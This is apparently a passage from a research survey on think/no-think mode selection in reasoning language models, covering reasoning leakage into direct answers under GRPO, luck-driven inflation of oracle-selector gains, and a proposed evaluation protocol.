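Some of the improvement in direct answers may come from reasoning written into the answers themselves. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO entirely in no-think mode and tested them on 90 AIME problems. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of words and phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. Before this training, the model already scored 74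 percent in think mode.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned something new or had started using its think mode again. They located the part of the hidden states that differs most between the think and no-think modes, which takes up eight of the 4,096 dimensions in each layer. While the trained model was answering, they replaced that part with the untrained model's values for the same text. Accuracy fell from 41 to 24 percent, erasing 75 percent of the gain from training. Replacing eight random dimensions erased none of the gain, and replacing the eight along which the hidden states vary most erased 22 percent. Putting the trained model's values into the untrained model transferred half of the gain.

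These percentages are rough because there were two answers per problem, and Zhu and colleagues made the swap only on the 8B model. But the result fits how GRPO works. Among answers to the same question, the right ones resembled think-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones did, so rewarding right answers pushes the model toward its think mode even though the reward has no term for think mode.

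A think/no-think policy can lower its thinking rate without reducing the amount of reasoning, because the model can reason in its visible answer instead. AutoThink's supposedly direct answers on AIME seem to be a clear example, at over 8,000 tokens each. AdaptThink on GSM8K seems to be a mild one at most. On the test questions the 7B model chose to answer directly, its answers grew from 341 tokens to 426, which leaves little room for added reasoning. Training probably made the model better at short solutions. Token counts that include the visible answer can distinguish these cases, which thinking rates alone can't.

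### Why oracle selectors look too good

Many papers motivate a selector by showing how well a perfect one would do. Liu and colleagues ran DiffAdapt's three strategies on every question and built an oracle selector that picks the correct strategy using the least compute. With Qwen3-4B, the oracle averaged 7.2 points more than the best fixed strategy over eight benchmarks. They treat this as a target for DiffAdapt.

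Part of that target is luck. Suppose all three strategies have a success rate of one half on some question. No choice among them can do better than one half, but if each strategy answers once, at least one will be right 87.5 percent of the time, and the oracle is scored as correct whenever that happens. If a fifth of the questions were like this, and on each of the others the strategies either all always succeeded or all always failed, the oracle would lead by 7.5 points even though no strategy was better than another on any question. It is unknown how much of the 7.2 points comes from luck, but the strategies do sample at random.

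Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. A selector that commits to one mode before seeing any answer can at best reach the larger of p_T and p_N. An oracle that looks at one answer from each mode first is right with probability

1 − (1 − p_T)(1 − p_N),

if the answers are independent. The second is never smaller, even when both success rates are known exactly. Using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models, Chen put the average difference at 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA. Those answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and more random sampling would probably widen the difference.

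Drawing several answers per mode and picking the mode with the higher measured rate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If both true rates are 0.5 and each mode gets eight answers, the higher measured rate will average about 0.60. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, examined this bias for oracles that choose among 21 models. With ten or fewer answers per question, it inflated accuracy by up to 8.7 percent. It shrinks slowly, in the simplest case in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. After they corrected for it, the oracle still averaged 88.8 percent over 16 benchmarks, compared with 82.4 percent for the best single model on each. Choosing between two modes of one model may gain less, because different models have different strengths.

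The simplest fix is again to choose on one half of the answers and score on the other. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, and sampled 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They then measured the share of problems on which a copy was right at least 10 percent of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem raised that share by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy. When they picked on eight answers and scored on the other eight, the advantage fell to 2.0 points.

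They also pooled each problem's 80 answers and randomly reassigned them to the five copies, which removes any real specialization. The oracle's apparent advantage was still 9.6 points on average. This test would need to be changed for think and no-think answers, because one mode is usually better overall and random reassignment would erase that difference too. Cakiroglu and colleagues give a second version that keeps each copy's total number of correct answers fixed.

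Splitting the answers slightly understates what a perfect selector could do, because eight answers identify the better option less reliably than sixteen. Even a properly measured oracle gap shows only that a good choice exists. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that such a gap doesn't show that any rule applied before answering could find that choice, and that one router's failure doesn't show that no router could find it. In a control experiment by Cakiroglu and colleagues, where a visible feature of the problem determined which copy was best, a router recovered 7.9 of 14.6 points. With the five ordinary copies, no router they tried produced a detectable gain.

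### A test protocol

A fair test of a selector needs a token limit high enough for the model to finish reasoning. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, and it scored 56.9 percent in think mode and 93.1 percent in no-think mode. Under that limit, a selector that never thinks beats always thinking by 36 points. Only 37 percent of the think-mode answers finished within the limit. Of those, 99 percent were right, compared with 32 percent of the ones that were cut off.

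A test of a selector could then run as follows:

1. Run both modes on every question, several times each, and report how many answers hit the limit. Eight answers per mode on MATH-500 would take Qwen3.5-9B about 43 million tokens. For a trained policy, force both modes in the trained model and in the original.
2. Split the answers to each question into two halves. Use one half to measure difficulty and build the oracle, and the other to measure accuracy and gain.
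3. Compare the selector with a random mix at the same token cost, counting the visible answer and any tokens spent on the choice. To see how far luck alone could go, repeat the random choice a few thousand times and record how often it matches the selector. Include always thinking and never thinking in the comparison.
4. Do this within each benchmark before averaging, so that recognizing the benchmark earns no credit.
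5. Report the rescues and harms among the questions sent to think mode, and the rescues missed and harms avoided among the rest. A selector that thinks too rarely will miss many rescues, while one that picks the wrong questions will also collect harms, and the two can have the same accuracy.
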